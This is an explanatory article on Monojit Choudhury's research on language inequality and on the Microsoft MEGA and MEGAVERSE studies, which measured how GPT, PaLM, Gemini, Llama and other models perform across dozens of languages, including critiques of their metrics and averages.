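# Monojit Choudhury and the MEGA and MEGAVERSE multilingual evaluations of generative AI

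## Choudhury's work on language inequality before 2023 and his link to the two studies

In two studies, MEGA and MEGAVERSE, Microsoft researchers measured how well AI language models work in languages other than English. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) tested mainly OpenAI's GPT models, on 16 datasets in 70 languages. *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) extended the work to 22 datasets, 83 languages and several rival models. Both found that the models generally did worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models.

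Monojit Choudhury wrote neither paper, though both draw on his earlier work. He is a professor in Abu Dhabi, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), where his field is natural language processing. He joined Microsoft Research India as a postdoctoral researcher soon after his doctorate. He was a principal researcher there from 2009 to 2022, then a principal applied scientist at Microsoft Turing until 2023, according to his MBZUAI faculty page, *Monojit Choudhury*. Turing built AI models for products such as Word and PowerPoint (MBZUAI, *Microsoft scientist brings tech acumen and a focus on more inclusive LLMs*, 2024). He still held the Abu Dhabi post in February 2026, when MBZUAI (2026) reported that he had launched a list of research questions on AI for the Global South.

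Choudhury's closest tie to the studies is through his student Kabir Ahuja, MEGA's first author. Choudhury himself is not among MEGA's twelve authors or MEGAVERSE's eleven. In the speaker notes to a Microsoft talk on the study (Ahuja and Ochieng, *MEGA*), Ahuja named Sunayana Sitaram and Choudhury as his joint supervisors at Microsoft Research India. Sitaram is the last-named author of both papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. At least six of MEGA's authors had published with Choudhury by early 2023. One of them, Krithika Ramesh, had just finished a survey with him and Sitaram, *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023), which argued that there are too many languages and cultures to build a bias test for each.

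### How researchers test a language model

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single byte. The tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, produces more tokens for the same text in some languages than in others. According to the 2023 paper *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, the tokenizer of ChatGPT and GPT-4 needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Italian as for the same text in English, 3 times as many for Arabic, and up to 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Where a company charges by the token, speakers of those languages pay more for the same content.

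A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is often the share it gets right. Two common ways to prepare a model for such a test are fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled examples of one task, for instance thousands of reviews marked as positive or negative. In few-shot prompting, the tester leaves the model unchanged and puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question.

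Most of Choudhury's work in this field before 2023 concerned an older generation of models, such as mBERT and XLM-R, trained on raw text in about 100 languages. Developers usually fine-tuned these models on English examples and then applied them directly to other languages, a technique known as zero-shot transfer. This could make language technology possible even in languages with no labelled data, but it was unclear how well it worked and for whom.

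### Six classes of languages

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), with Choudhury as last-named author, opens by comparing the data available for two official languages, leaving the reader to guess which. One has about 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in two large catalogues of language data. The other has 18 million speakers, 5,500 articles and two entries. The difference in speaker numbers clearly does not explain a gap that large.

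They then measured each language by its number of Wikipedia pages, as an estimate of the raw text available, and by its number of labelled datasets in the two catalogues. Each dataset counted as one unit whatever its size, because tasks need very different amounts of data (millions of examples for machine translation, perhaps 100,000 for question answering). The languages fell into six groups.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
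|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

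Classes 0 and 1 contain 97 per cent of these languages and have about 2 billion speakers. The seven languages of class 5 have a third of all the speakers counted. Class 3 languages have plenty of raw text but few labelled datasets, so models that learn from raw text helped them a good deal. Joshi and colleagues expected the same models to make matters worse for class 0 languages, because those languages have virtually no text.

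Because data is scarce, developers also never meet certain kinds of grammar. Of 1,139 grammatical categories in a standard database of the world's languages, 549 occur only in the less-supported classes, 0 to 2. Joshi and colleagues linked this to the errors of a multilingual system that matched English sentences with their translations. Its error rate was 60.7 per cent for Amharic and 7.8 per cent for Arabic, although both are Semitic languages. Amharic has nine of the neglected features and Arabic has none. But Amharic, a class 2 language, also has far less data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of grammar from that of data.

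The classes are based on two catalogues and one encyclopedia as they stood around 2020, so they rank languages only roughly, but they have become a convenient shorthand. In MEGA, Ahuja and colleagues used them to colour a chart of how much GPT-3.5 improved in each language when the researchers first translated the test question into English.

### What counts as the better model

*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (2021), by Choudhury and Amit Deshpande, starts with the problem of choosing between two multilingual models when each does better in some languages. For example, in a comparison across 15 languages, model A might win in ten and model B in three, with ties in two. Researchers in the field usually compared the models' unweighted average scores across languages, and seldom gave a reason for doing so. But in an average, a gain in English can cancel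 out a loss in Swahili, and a model can have a respectable average even if it barely works in one of the languages.

An invented case with three languages makes the alternatives easier to see. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | English | Hindi | Swahili | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 54 | 68 | 54 |

Choudhury and Deshpande borrowed their criteria from economics and moral philosophy. The least controversial is Pareto dominance: A dominates B if A scores at least as high on every task in every language, or a<sub>ij</sub> ≥ b<sub>ij</sub> for all tasks i and languages j. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other available model dominates it. Here neither model dominates the other, so if they are the only two available, both are Pareto-optimal and the criterion doesn't settle the choice. If B's developers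 raised its scores to 90, 80 and 54, B would dominate A and the criterion would favor B.

A utilitarian picks the model with the highest average score, which is A if all languages count equally. If Swahili counts for more than about 42 per cent and English and Hindi share the rest evenly, B has the higher average. A strict egalitarian wants equal scores, and B comes closer, with a spread of 26 points against A's 50. But a model that scored 40 in all three languages would satisfy this rule perfectly and serve nobody better than A does. Largely for this reason, Choudhury and Deshpande rejected equal accuracy as a rule for choosing models, but they kept it as a long-term goal.

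They favoured choosing the model whose lowest score is highest, a criterion from the political philosopher John Rawls. That model is B, whose lowest score is 54, compared with 40 for A. If two models tie on their lowest score, their second-lowest scores are compared, and so on. The rule also has a utilitarian defence. A developer rarely knows how much each language will matter once people use the system. In the worst case, all the weight falls on the model's weakest language, so B guarantees a higher score than A.

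Published results show that the choice of rule can matter in practice. On one benchmark for labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, the models XLM-R and MMTE had nearly the same average, 72.6 and 72.3, but XLM-R scored 15.9 in its worst language and MMTE scored 43.1. MMTE would have won under the Rawlsian rule on three of that benchmark's nine tasks. On another set of nine tasks, the rules mostly gave the same result. A model called Unicoder had the best average on seven tasks and the best minimum on seven.

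An obvious weakness is that one faulty test set can decide the whole comparison. Choudhury and Deshpande advised researchers to inspect unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and to state which idea of fairness they were using. A more serious problem is that their scheme counts each language as one unit, whether it has a thousand speakers or half a billion. They argued that this was the only workable approach while benchmarks measured accuracy on linguistic tasks rather than usefulness to people. They noted that a predictive keyboard may be far more useful to some communities than a system that labels parts of speech.

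MEGA cites the paper when it compares GPT-4 with two GPT-3.5 models. Ahuja and colleagues called GPT-4 "Pareto Optimal" on every dataset except one for summarising news, where GPT-3.5 did better in some languages. But a model can do worse in some languages and still be Pareto-optimal, as models A and B both show. Ahuja and colleagues were describing dominance, a stronger claim, meaning that GPT-4 did at least as well in every language on the other datasets.

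### Tests for mixed languages and for dialogue

Many bilingual people mix their languages. Code-mixed text, such as a message that moves between Hindi and English, is common in informal chat, but labelled examples are scarce even when both languages are well supported. *GLUECoS* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2020), which Sitaram and Choudhury co-wrote, introduced a benchmark for code-mixed English-Hindi and English-Spanish. It covers six tasks, from identifying the language of each word to answering questions.

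Five of the tasks came from earlier work. The sixth used a new dataset for natural language inference, in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from a text or contradicts it. The dataset has only 1,300 examples, and its texts are conversations that mix English with Hindi written in Roman letters. In most tasks, the best results came from mBERT after further training on code-mixed text, most of it artificially generated. Khanuja and colleagues inferred that a mixed language has features that its two component languages don't account for, and that a model needs training on mixed text itself. MEGA and MEGAVERSE both use the inference dataset, along with a collection of English-Spanish tweets that GLUECoS had taken from other researchers.

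MEGAVERSE added *X-RiSAWOZ* (Moradshahi, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue dataset on which Choudhury was one of 19 authors. It is based on a large Chinese collection of conversations in which a user asks an assistant for help with tasks such as finding a hotel. Professional translators put 1,300 of these dialogues into English. The team then machine-translated the English into French, Hindi, Korean and mixed English-Hindi, and bilingual speakers corrected the results using software that checked names and values for consistency. Each version has more than 18,000 utterances.

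The task is harder than answering a single question because at every turn the assistant must track what the user wants, decide whether to consult a database, choose an action and phrase a reply. A mistake in an early turn can spoil the later ones. Even after some training on translated dialogues, the team's own system successfully completed between 2.3 and 17.2 per cent of conversations, depending on the language.

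### Predicting scores where no test exists

New datasets fill gaps one at a time, and the gaps are large. *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2022), which Kabir Ahuja wrote with both his supervisors among the co-authors, reviewed 18 multilingual benchmarks from 2015 to 2021. The median benchmark covered 11 languages, while the models supported about 100. Swahili, the most common class 2 language in the benchmarks, appeared in only five.

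The researchers set out to estimate the missing scores, which was the aim of a Microsoft project called LITMUS (Linguistically Informed Training and Testing of Multilingual Systems). They used the languages in which a language model already had scores to fit a statistical model that relates each score to facts about the language. These include how much text in that language the language model was trained on, how well the tokenizer handles it, how closely its grammar resembles that of the language used for fine-tuning, and how many word pieces the two languages share. The statistical model can then estimate a score for a language with no test set. To check the estimates, the researchers hid one language at a time and compared its predicted score with the real one.

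The alternative is to use a machine translation of an English test. This worked better than prediction on two benchmarks whose foreign-language versions had been translated from English, with average errors of 2.7 and 3.4 points, against 3.4 and 4.5 for the better predictor. On TyDiQA, whose questions were collected separately in each language, the translated test was off by 7.8 points, no better than guessing the average of the other languages, while the better predictor was off by 4.7. The TyDiQA result counts for more because its questions are closer to what real users would type.

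Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues, in *LITMUS Predictor*, turned the method into a tool for developers. A user enters a budget for labelling new examples, and the tool searches for the way to divide it between languages that gives the highest predicted average score or, following Choudhury and Deshpande, the highest predicted minimum. For languages with some test data, the predictions were off by less than one percentage point on average. For languages with none, the average error was between 4.6 and 9.9 points, depending on the task. Srinivasan and colleagues called both sets of predictions "fairly accurate", which is generous, because an error of nearly ten points could easily reverse the ranking of two models. Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues were more cautious in an earlier paper on the method, *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (2021), where they conceded that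 it might need improvement before it worked for unseen languages.

Microsoft has since ended the project, according to its *LITMUS* page. In an April 2023 talk, *Predicting and Explaining Cross-lingual Zero-shot and Few-shot Transfer in LLMs*, Choudhury (2023) said the project had a useful by-product, because researchers must find out which factors drive a score in order to predict it. MEGA tested two of the same factors, tokenizer quality and the amount of training text, to try to explain why GPT models did well in some languages and badly in others.

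## MEGA in 2023: how GPT models scored across 70 languages

When Ahuja and colleagues released the first version of MEGA in March 2023, most published tests of GPT models were in English. That version covered eight datasets and 33 languages, and its only OpenAI model was text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3.5 family. The final version, presented at a conference in Singapore that December, added GPT-3.5-Turbo (the model then behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4, and covered 16 datasets and 70 languages. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so the scores show what 2023 systems could do.

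The researchers compared the GPT models with BLOOMZ, an open model trained on text in 46 languages, and with several fine-tuned models. The main ones were TULRv6, a Microsoft model that led a major multilingual benchmark at the time, and MuRIL, which specialises in Indian languages.

Most of MEGA's coverage of 70 languages comes from only three datasets, for labelling parts of speech (38 languages), labelling names (48) and summarising news (44). No other dataset covers more than 15 languages. MEGA therefore provides no evidence, for about half of the 70, on whether a model can answer a question about a text or tell what follows from it.

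### How the tests worked

Each item in XCOPA, one of the commonsense datasets, has a premise and two sentences, and the model must pick the likelier cause or result. *Exploring Cross-lingual Latent Transplantation* (2024) reprints an item whose premise is that a girl squeezed her nose. The possible causes are that the baby drooled on the bib or that the baby soiled his diaper.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, the prompt opened with a description of the task. Next came the solved examples, usually four or eight. A template put each one into the same standard wording, ending with a request to pick the more plausible option, and the correct answer followed. The test question came last, in the same template but without its answer. Leaving out the opening description, the prompt was:

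T(x<sub>1</sub>) V(y<sub>1</sub>) … T(x<sub>k</sub>) V(y<sub>k</sub>) T(x<sub>test</sub>)

Here x is a question, y its answer, T the template, V the wording of the answer and k the number of examples.

On multiple-choice tasks, MEGA counted an output as correct only if it matched the expected wording. Rules like this can produce misleading scores. *Exploring Cross-lingual Latent Transplantation* reports that the model Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored zero on the English version of XCOPA because its answers did not fit the format the scoring program expected.

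Ahuja and colleagues compared three ways of handling a question in, say, Tamil:

| Strategy | Solved examples | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual prompting | Tamil | Tamil |
| Cross-lingual prompting | English | Tamil |
| Translate-test | English | Tamil, machine-translated into English |

Monolingual prompting needs a few labelled examples in the language being tested, and translate-test needs a system that can translate that language (the researchers used Microsoft's Bing Translator). Text-davinci-003 did about equally well with examples in English and in the language of the question. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with English examples, especially on questions in Quechua and Haitian Creole, according to June 2023 slides by Ahuja and colleagues.

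The researchers chose each template by its results in English and then used it for every language, which might have disadvantaged the other languages. To check, they chose templates separately for four cases. On XNLI, an inference test, the same template scored best for Urdu and Swahili. On XCOPA, a new template raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score in Haitian Creole from 72 to 75.6 per cent but slightly lowered it in Tamil. Most of the gaps between languages in the main results are much larger than these changes.

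### The gap in inference, and the lead of older models

XNLI tests natural language inference (does one sentence follow from another?) with three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33 per cent. Professional translators produced the non-English versions, which means that every language has the same questions. These are the scores without translation into English, as percentages of correct answers:

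| Model | English | Swahili | Urdu | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULRv6 (fine-tuned) | 93.3 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4 | 84.9 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.2 | 56.3 | 49.1 | 62.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 59.3 |
| BLOOMZ | 67.5 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 54.2 |

GPT-4 narrowed the gap between English and Urdu to 17 points, from 27 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But TULRv6 had a gap of only 11 points, and its score in Urdu was close to GPT-4's in English.

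The older kind of model led on most other tasks too. TULRv6 averaged 93.2 per cent on PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, against GPT-4's 73.0. TULRv6 was also 13 to 18 points ahead on three reading-comprehension datasets. On a version of XNLI in 11 Indian languages, MuRIL averaged 76.0 per cent and GPT-4 66.8. But GPT-4 led on XCOPA, averaging about 90 per cent outside English against about 82 for TULRv6.

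The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models had further training on each task, while the GPT models had only a handful of examples in a prompt. Still, a fine-tuned model that already existed could answer many more of the Urdu or Swahili questions than GPT-4, so the questions themselves don't explain GPT-4's lower scores in those languages. In 2023, a developer who needed one fixed task in many languages would usually have done better with a fine-tuned model, if labelled examples of the task existed.

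### When translating into English helps

In the March version, which tested only text-davinci-003 with all three strategies, translate-test performed best overall. GPT-4's results complicated that finding. On XCOPA, where guessing gives 50 per cent, GPT-4 scored 99.6 per cent in English. The table below gives its scores in other languages, first without translation and then with it.

| Language | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
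|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 53.8 → 87.0 | 59.0 → 87.0 | 79.6 → 91.4 |
| Haitian Creole | 75.0 → 82.8 | 72.0 → 79.4 | 93.2 → 85.8 |
| Swahili | 63.6 → 82.8 | 82.0 → 77.6 | 94.4 → 83.4 |
| Estonian | 87.8 → 89.6 | 90.6 → 88.2 | 98.8 → 94.4 |
| Quechua | 54.8 → 50.0 | 54.6 → 50.0 | 58.6 → 85.8 |

In Swahili, the three models' scores ranged from 63.6 to 94.4 per cent without translation, but were all between 77.6 and 83.4 after the questions were translated into English. GPT-4 made almost no mistakes on the English originals, so most of its mistakes on the translated Swahili questions probably came from the translation. With translate-test, scores therefore depend on the translator's weakness in a language instead of the model's. It helps when the model does worse on the untranslated questions than on the machine-translated English, which was still true of GPT-4 in Tamil but no longer in Swahili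 or Haitian Creole. On XStoryCloze, where the model chooses the ending of a short story, translation raised GPT-4's score in Burmese from 77.6 to 93.2 per cent and lowered it in Swahili from 98.4 to 93.6.

The most impressive apparent gain, Quechua's 85.8 per cent, is probably an error. It matches the figure for Haitian Creole exactly, and both GPT-3.5 models scored 50.0 per cent on the supposedly translated Quechua questions, no better than guessing. In the March version, Ahuja and colleagues gave no translate-test score for Quechua because Bing Translator did not support it. Microsoft's *Translator language support*, a list from about 2024, includes Haitian Creole and Tamil but not Quechua. The safer figure is GPT-4's 58.6 per cent without translation, only slightly above chance. Quechua and Haitian Creole were already problem cases in *XCOPA* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset,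 because the multilingual models of that time had not been trained on text in either language.

Even when translation improved a language's score, the score rarely matched the one in English. With translation, GPT-3.5-Turbo's XNLI score in Urdu rose from 49 to 54 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) found a similar gap in fact-checking. Translation raised a Llama model's accuracy on Romanian claims from 18 to 51 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on English claims.

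Later studies also suggest that the benefit of translation depends on how well the model already handles the language. In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-v3.1 on exam questions in ten languages. Translation raised its score from 39.0 to 61.6 per cent in Yoruba and from 72.0 to 80.0 in Sinhala, but made almost no difference in Chinese or Spanish. The low-resource languages gained most even though their translations were the least accurate. Korean fits this pattern less well, as its score rose from 36.1 to 84.8 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a severe shortage of Korean in the training data, but that is hard to believe because there is so much Korean text online. A problem with the format of the answers seems at least as likely.

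One model's result also may not hold for another. On XCOPA, DeepSeek-v3.1 did better in Swahili with translation (91.8 per cent against 87.4), whereas GPT-4 did better without it in MEGA. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini models did better in the original language than in English translation in every language it tested. It may be best to decide whether to translate question by question. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained models to call a translator only when they were likely to misread the original. For one small model, this raised average accuracy by 8.4 points over standard training of the same kind, with the largest gains in low-resource languages.

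Ahuja and colleagues also warned that translation can lose local knowledge and shades of meaning, and that developers who rely on it would have to rethink their safety filters and add them at the translation stage.

### Two proposed causes

One possible reason the models did so much worse in some languages is tokenizer fertility, the average number of pieces the tokenizer splits a word into. Fertility is a little over 1 for English, but Ahuja and colleagues found that it was about 10 for Tamil and Malayalam with OpenAI's tokenizer, which cut many words into fragments smaller than a letter.

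High fertility raises the price for customers who pay by the token and uses up more of the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Text-davinci-003 had a window of 4,096 tokens, so at ten tokens a word, about 400 words of Tamil would fill it. Ahuja and colleagues also suspected that a model represents a word's meaning less well when it receives the word in fragments.

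Tokenizers have improved since then. *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025) measured Llama 4's fertility at 5.9 for Tamil and 4.6 for Malayalam, and found that the model needed 2.3 times as many tokens as Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct a Tamil sentence. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), OpenAI's newer tokenizer lowered fertility for Yoruba from 3.1 to 2.3, while English stayed at 1.2.

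The other possible explanation is the amount of training text in each language. Ahuja and colleagues tested both by calculating the correlation between each factor and the models' scores across languages. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the two fall on a straight line when plotted, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If both explanations are right, the correlation should be negative for fertility and positive for training data.

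| Test | Fertility, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Fertility, GPT-4 | Training data, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Training data, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, with the Indian version | −0.78 | −0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| XCOPA | −0.98 | −0.96 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| XStoryCloze | −0.75 | −0.92 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Fertility correlated well with the scores on all three tests. The amount of training data did so on XNLI, but its correlations with GPT-4's scores on XCOPA and both models' scores on XStoryCloze could easily be due to chance, since those two tests each cover only about ten languages. In their slides, Ahuja and colleagues claimed strong correlations with training data only for "a subset of tasks".

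These figures can't show that either scarce training data or high tokenizer fertility causes low scores, because the first leads to the second. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from samples of text, so a language that is rare in the samples gets few tokens of its own, and its words are split into more pieces. The measure of training data is also indirect. OpenAI published a breakdown by language for GPT-3 but not for its successors, so the researchers used GPT-3's figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, whose training data may have been quite different.

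In *The Token Tax*, a larger study of tokenizers, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on five school and university subjects in 16 African languages. For the ten models whose fertility they could calculate, accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of these relationships remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lundin and colleagues acknowledged that they, too, had not separated the effect of fertility from that of training data, which would require training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers.

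French and Japanese are both in class 5, the best-supported resource class, but GPT-3's training data contained far more French. On PAWS-X, text-davinci-003 scored 10 points higher in French than in Japanese (70.7 against 60.6 per cent), GPT-3.5-Turbo 5 points higher, and GPT-4 about one point higher (72.6 against 71.5). The extra French data may not explain these gaps, because TULRv6, which was trained quite differently, also scored 6 points higher in French. The Japanese questions may be harder, or Japanese may be harder for any model that learned mainly from European languages.

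### Results that do not fit

GPT-4 scored higher in Swahili (81.8) and Indonesian (80.8) than in English (72.9) on TyDiQA, a reading-comprehension test in which the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit when the output shares some words with the correct answer. The results show that data and tokenizers don't explain all the differences between languages.

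GPT-4 scored 9 points higher in Swahili than in English on TyDiQA, but this doesn't mean it had a better command of Swahili. TyDiQA's questions differ from language to language, and the Swahili ones are probably easier, since TULRv6 and BLOOMZ also scored higher in Swahili than in English, by 2 and 4 points. Part of GPT-4's difference remains unexplained. Its English score was oddly low, slightly below text-davinci-003's 73.7, a small exception to Ahuja and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 dominated older GPT models.

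Scores for labelling names followed a stranger pattern. GPT-4 scored 49.7 in English, 69.8 in Quechua and 73.9 in Yoruba, but 18.5 in Chinese and 2.5 in Thai. Easy questions cannot fully explain GPT-4's high score in Yoruba, because the fine-tuned model XLM-R scored far lower in Yoruba (37.0) than in English (85.4). In Thai, XLM-R scored 0.7, even lower than GPT-4, which points to a fault in the Thai data or in how the test splits Thai text, which has no spaces between words.

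Other low scores came from the testing procedure. Text-davinci-003 scored 5.8 in Telugu on TyDiQA, but it rarely received the text that contained the answer. Telugu passages took up so many tokens that the prompt often would not fit in the model's context window. Ahuja and colleagues therefore cut each passage into short chunks, used a second OpenAI model to find the chunk closest in meaning to the question, and gave text-davinci-003 only that chunk. The chosen chunk contained the answer 86 per cent of the time in English, 14 per cent in Bengali and about 6 per cent in Telugu.

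GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had a larger context window and received whole passages, scored 70.9 in Telugu. The two models differ in other ways, so the retrieval step may not account for the entire difference, but 5.8 is a poor measure of text-davinci-003's grasp of Telugu. It is more useful as an indication of the service a Telugu speaker would have received from a product built the same way, since the tokenizer made retrieval necessary and the retrieval model then failed at it.

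### What Ahuja and colleagues concluded

In March 2023, Ahuja and colleagues still thought that better prompts might raise the scores. By the final version, they doubted that prompting alone could close the gap and called for training data that represents more languages. The XCOPA results partly support them. Translation recovered much of the lost accuracy for a language like Tamil without any retraining, but it wasn't an option for Quechua because the translator didn't support it.

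They also wanted much wider testing, by both people and programs. The existing datasets contained very little from African languages or the Indigenous languages of the Americas. In their slides, the researchers proposed adding datasets from Masakhane and AmericasNLP, two research communities that work on these languages. When they machine-translated a prompt into Marathi, the translation swapped the two sentences the model was supposed to compare, which changed the question. Partly for this reason, they recommended that a native speaker verify every translated prompt. They also recommended that developers combine automatic scores with user feedback before deploying a model in a new language.

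## MEGAVERSE in 2024: more models, more languages and the problem of leaked test data

MEGA compared OpenAI's models with only one other prompted model, BLOOMZ. For MEGAVERSE, a largely overlapping Microsoft team, whose first author was Sanchit Ahuja rather than Kabir Ahuja, brought in models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Ahuja and colleagues released a first version in November 2023 and a revised one in April 2024, which they presented in Mexico City that June. They kept MEGA's 16 datasets and added six:

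| Dataset | What the model must do | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| AfriQA | Answer a question without a passage to consult | 10 |
| Belebele | Answer a multiple-choice question about a passage | 23 |
| IN22 | Translate between English and Indian languages | 14 |
| X-RiSAWOZ | Act as an assistant in a dialogue | 6 |
| MaRVL | Judge whether a statement fits a pair of images | 5 |
| XM-3600 | Write a caption for an image | 20 |

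The new text models were Google's PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and Gemma, Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral are open models, which anyone can download, and the versions in the study had between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro were available only as paid online services. Ahuja and colleagues conceded that comparing open models with these services may be unfair, because a company can run other systems around its model, but developers in 2024 also had to choose between the two.

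MEGAVERSE covers 83 languages in total, but its coverage is uneven. To save money, the researchers left many models out of some tests and ran others on part of the data. Belebele exists in 122 languages, but they used 23, none of them from India or sub-Saharan Africa.

### Commercial and open models

Large commercial models generally beat the smaller open ones, most clearly in low-resource languages. The table gives accuracy on XNLI, where random guessing would score about 33 per cent, and average F1 scores on AfriQA. Most prompts used examples in the language of the question.

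| Model | XNLI, English | XNLI, Swahili | AfriQA, 10 African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 89.5 | 76.7 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 84.9 | 70.9 | 27.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 79.0 | 67.1 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.2 | 56.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.3 | 39.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.9 | 43.3 | 0.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 43.4 | 33.5 | 1.6 |

Mistral scored about 10 points lower in Swahili than in English. This gap is smaller than GPT-4's 14 points, but only because Mistral did poorly in English and no better than guessing in Swahili.

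On AfriQA, GPT-4's scores ranged from 11.6 in Wolof and 15.0 in Fon to 38.7 in Swahili and 44.7 in Igbo. AfriQA provides no passage, so a wrong answer may come from missing knowledge as much as from weak language skills, and there is no English version for comparison. The Llama 2 scores are also suspicious because the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions have identical scores in nine of the ten languages, which would be unlikely if the test were measuring what each had learned. Llama 2 was probably very bad at the task, but a score of 0.9 doesn't show precisely how bad.

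The translation tests showed that models could read some languages better than they could write them. Ahuja and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which counts the characters and words a translation shares with a reference. On general texts, GPT-4 scored 57.7 from Assamese into English and 33.7 from English into Assamese. Llama 2 70B scored 23.6 from Hindi into English and 1.2 from English into Hindi. Scores in different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but Llama 2 clearly could not write usable Hindi. IndicTrans2, a system built for Indian languages, beat GPT-4 in all 14 languages when translating from English.

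The largest model did not always score highest. GPT-4 identified the sentiment of English-Spanish tweets correctly 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 69.3 per cent for a fine-tuned mBERT, a much older and smaller model.

### Captions and scripts

For the image tests, the researchers compared GPT-4-Vision and Gemini-Pro-Vision with three open models from the LLaVA family. On XM-3600, they scored captions with chrF, a measure like chrF++ that uses only characters. Grouped by script, the average scores are:

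| Model | 14 languages in Latin script | 6 languages in other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Vision | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 30.8 | 18.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.3 | 12.7 |
| BakLLaVA | 16.3 | 0.3 |

Japanese and Korean, at under 16 each, and Chinese, at about 10, lower GPT-4-Vision's average for non-Latin scripts. It scored 32.4 in Thai, slightly above its scores in Czech, Finnish and Turkish, and almost as high in Russian (30.8). The measure is probably part of the cause, because a Chinese word is often only one or two characters long, so two good captions that use different words may share almost no characters. BakLLaVA's scores near zero need another explanation. It may have answered in English whatever the language of the request, in which case its captions would share some letters with a Polish reference but none with a Thai one.

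Scores on MaRVL also give little support to a simple ranking of languages by resources. GPT-4-Vision judged 77 per cent of the statements correctly, while the other models scored not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4-Vision's lowest score was in Chinese (71 per cent), below Swahili (74) and Tamil (78). However, native speakers chose different images for each language, so the Chinese items may be harder.

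### Averages over different languages

Google's PaLM 2 did not support some of the languages in the benchmark. Ahuja and colleagues averaged each model's scores over only the languages it supported, which can inflate the average of a model that does not support difficult ones. On XCOPA, PaLM 2 averaged 95.6 per cent and GPT-4 90.7, but PaLM 2's average omits Haitian Creole, Quechua and Tamil, and GPT-4's two lowest scores were in Quechua and Tamil. GPT-4 scored higher than PaLM 2 on the seven languages that both models covered.

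The same correction changes the picture on other tests:

| Test | Published averages: PaLM 2, GPT-4 | Languages both covered | Averages on those: PaLM 2, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 95.6, 90.7 | 7 | 95.6, 96.5 |
| Parts of speech (UDPOS) | 70.2, 66.6 | 26 | 70.2, 70.5 |
| TyDiQA | 76.5, 71.5 | 8 | 76.5, 71.4 |
| XNLI | 76.4, 75.4 | 14 | 81.1, 75.9 |

On parts of speech, PaLM 2's lead becomes a tie. On XNLI, its lead grows from one point to five, because its published average is 76.4 but the 14 underlying scores average 81.1. The paper's text also ranks GPT-4 above PaLM 2 on TyDiQA, although PaLM 2 scored five points higher. The overall finding that GPT-4 beat PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro on more datasets may still be right, but the margins are unreliable.

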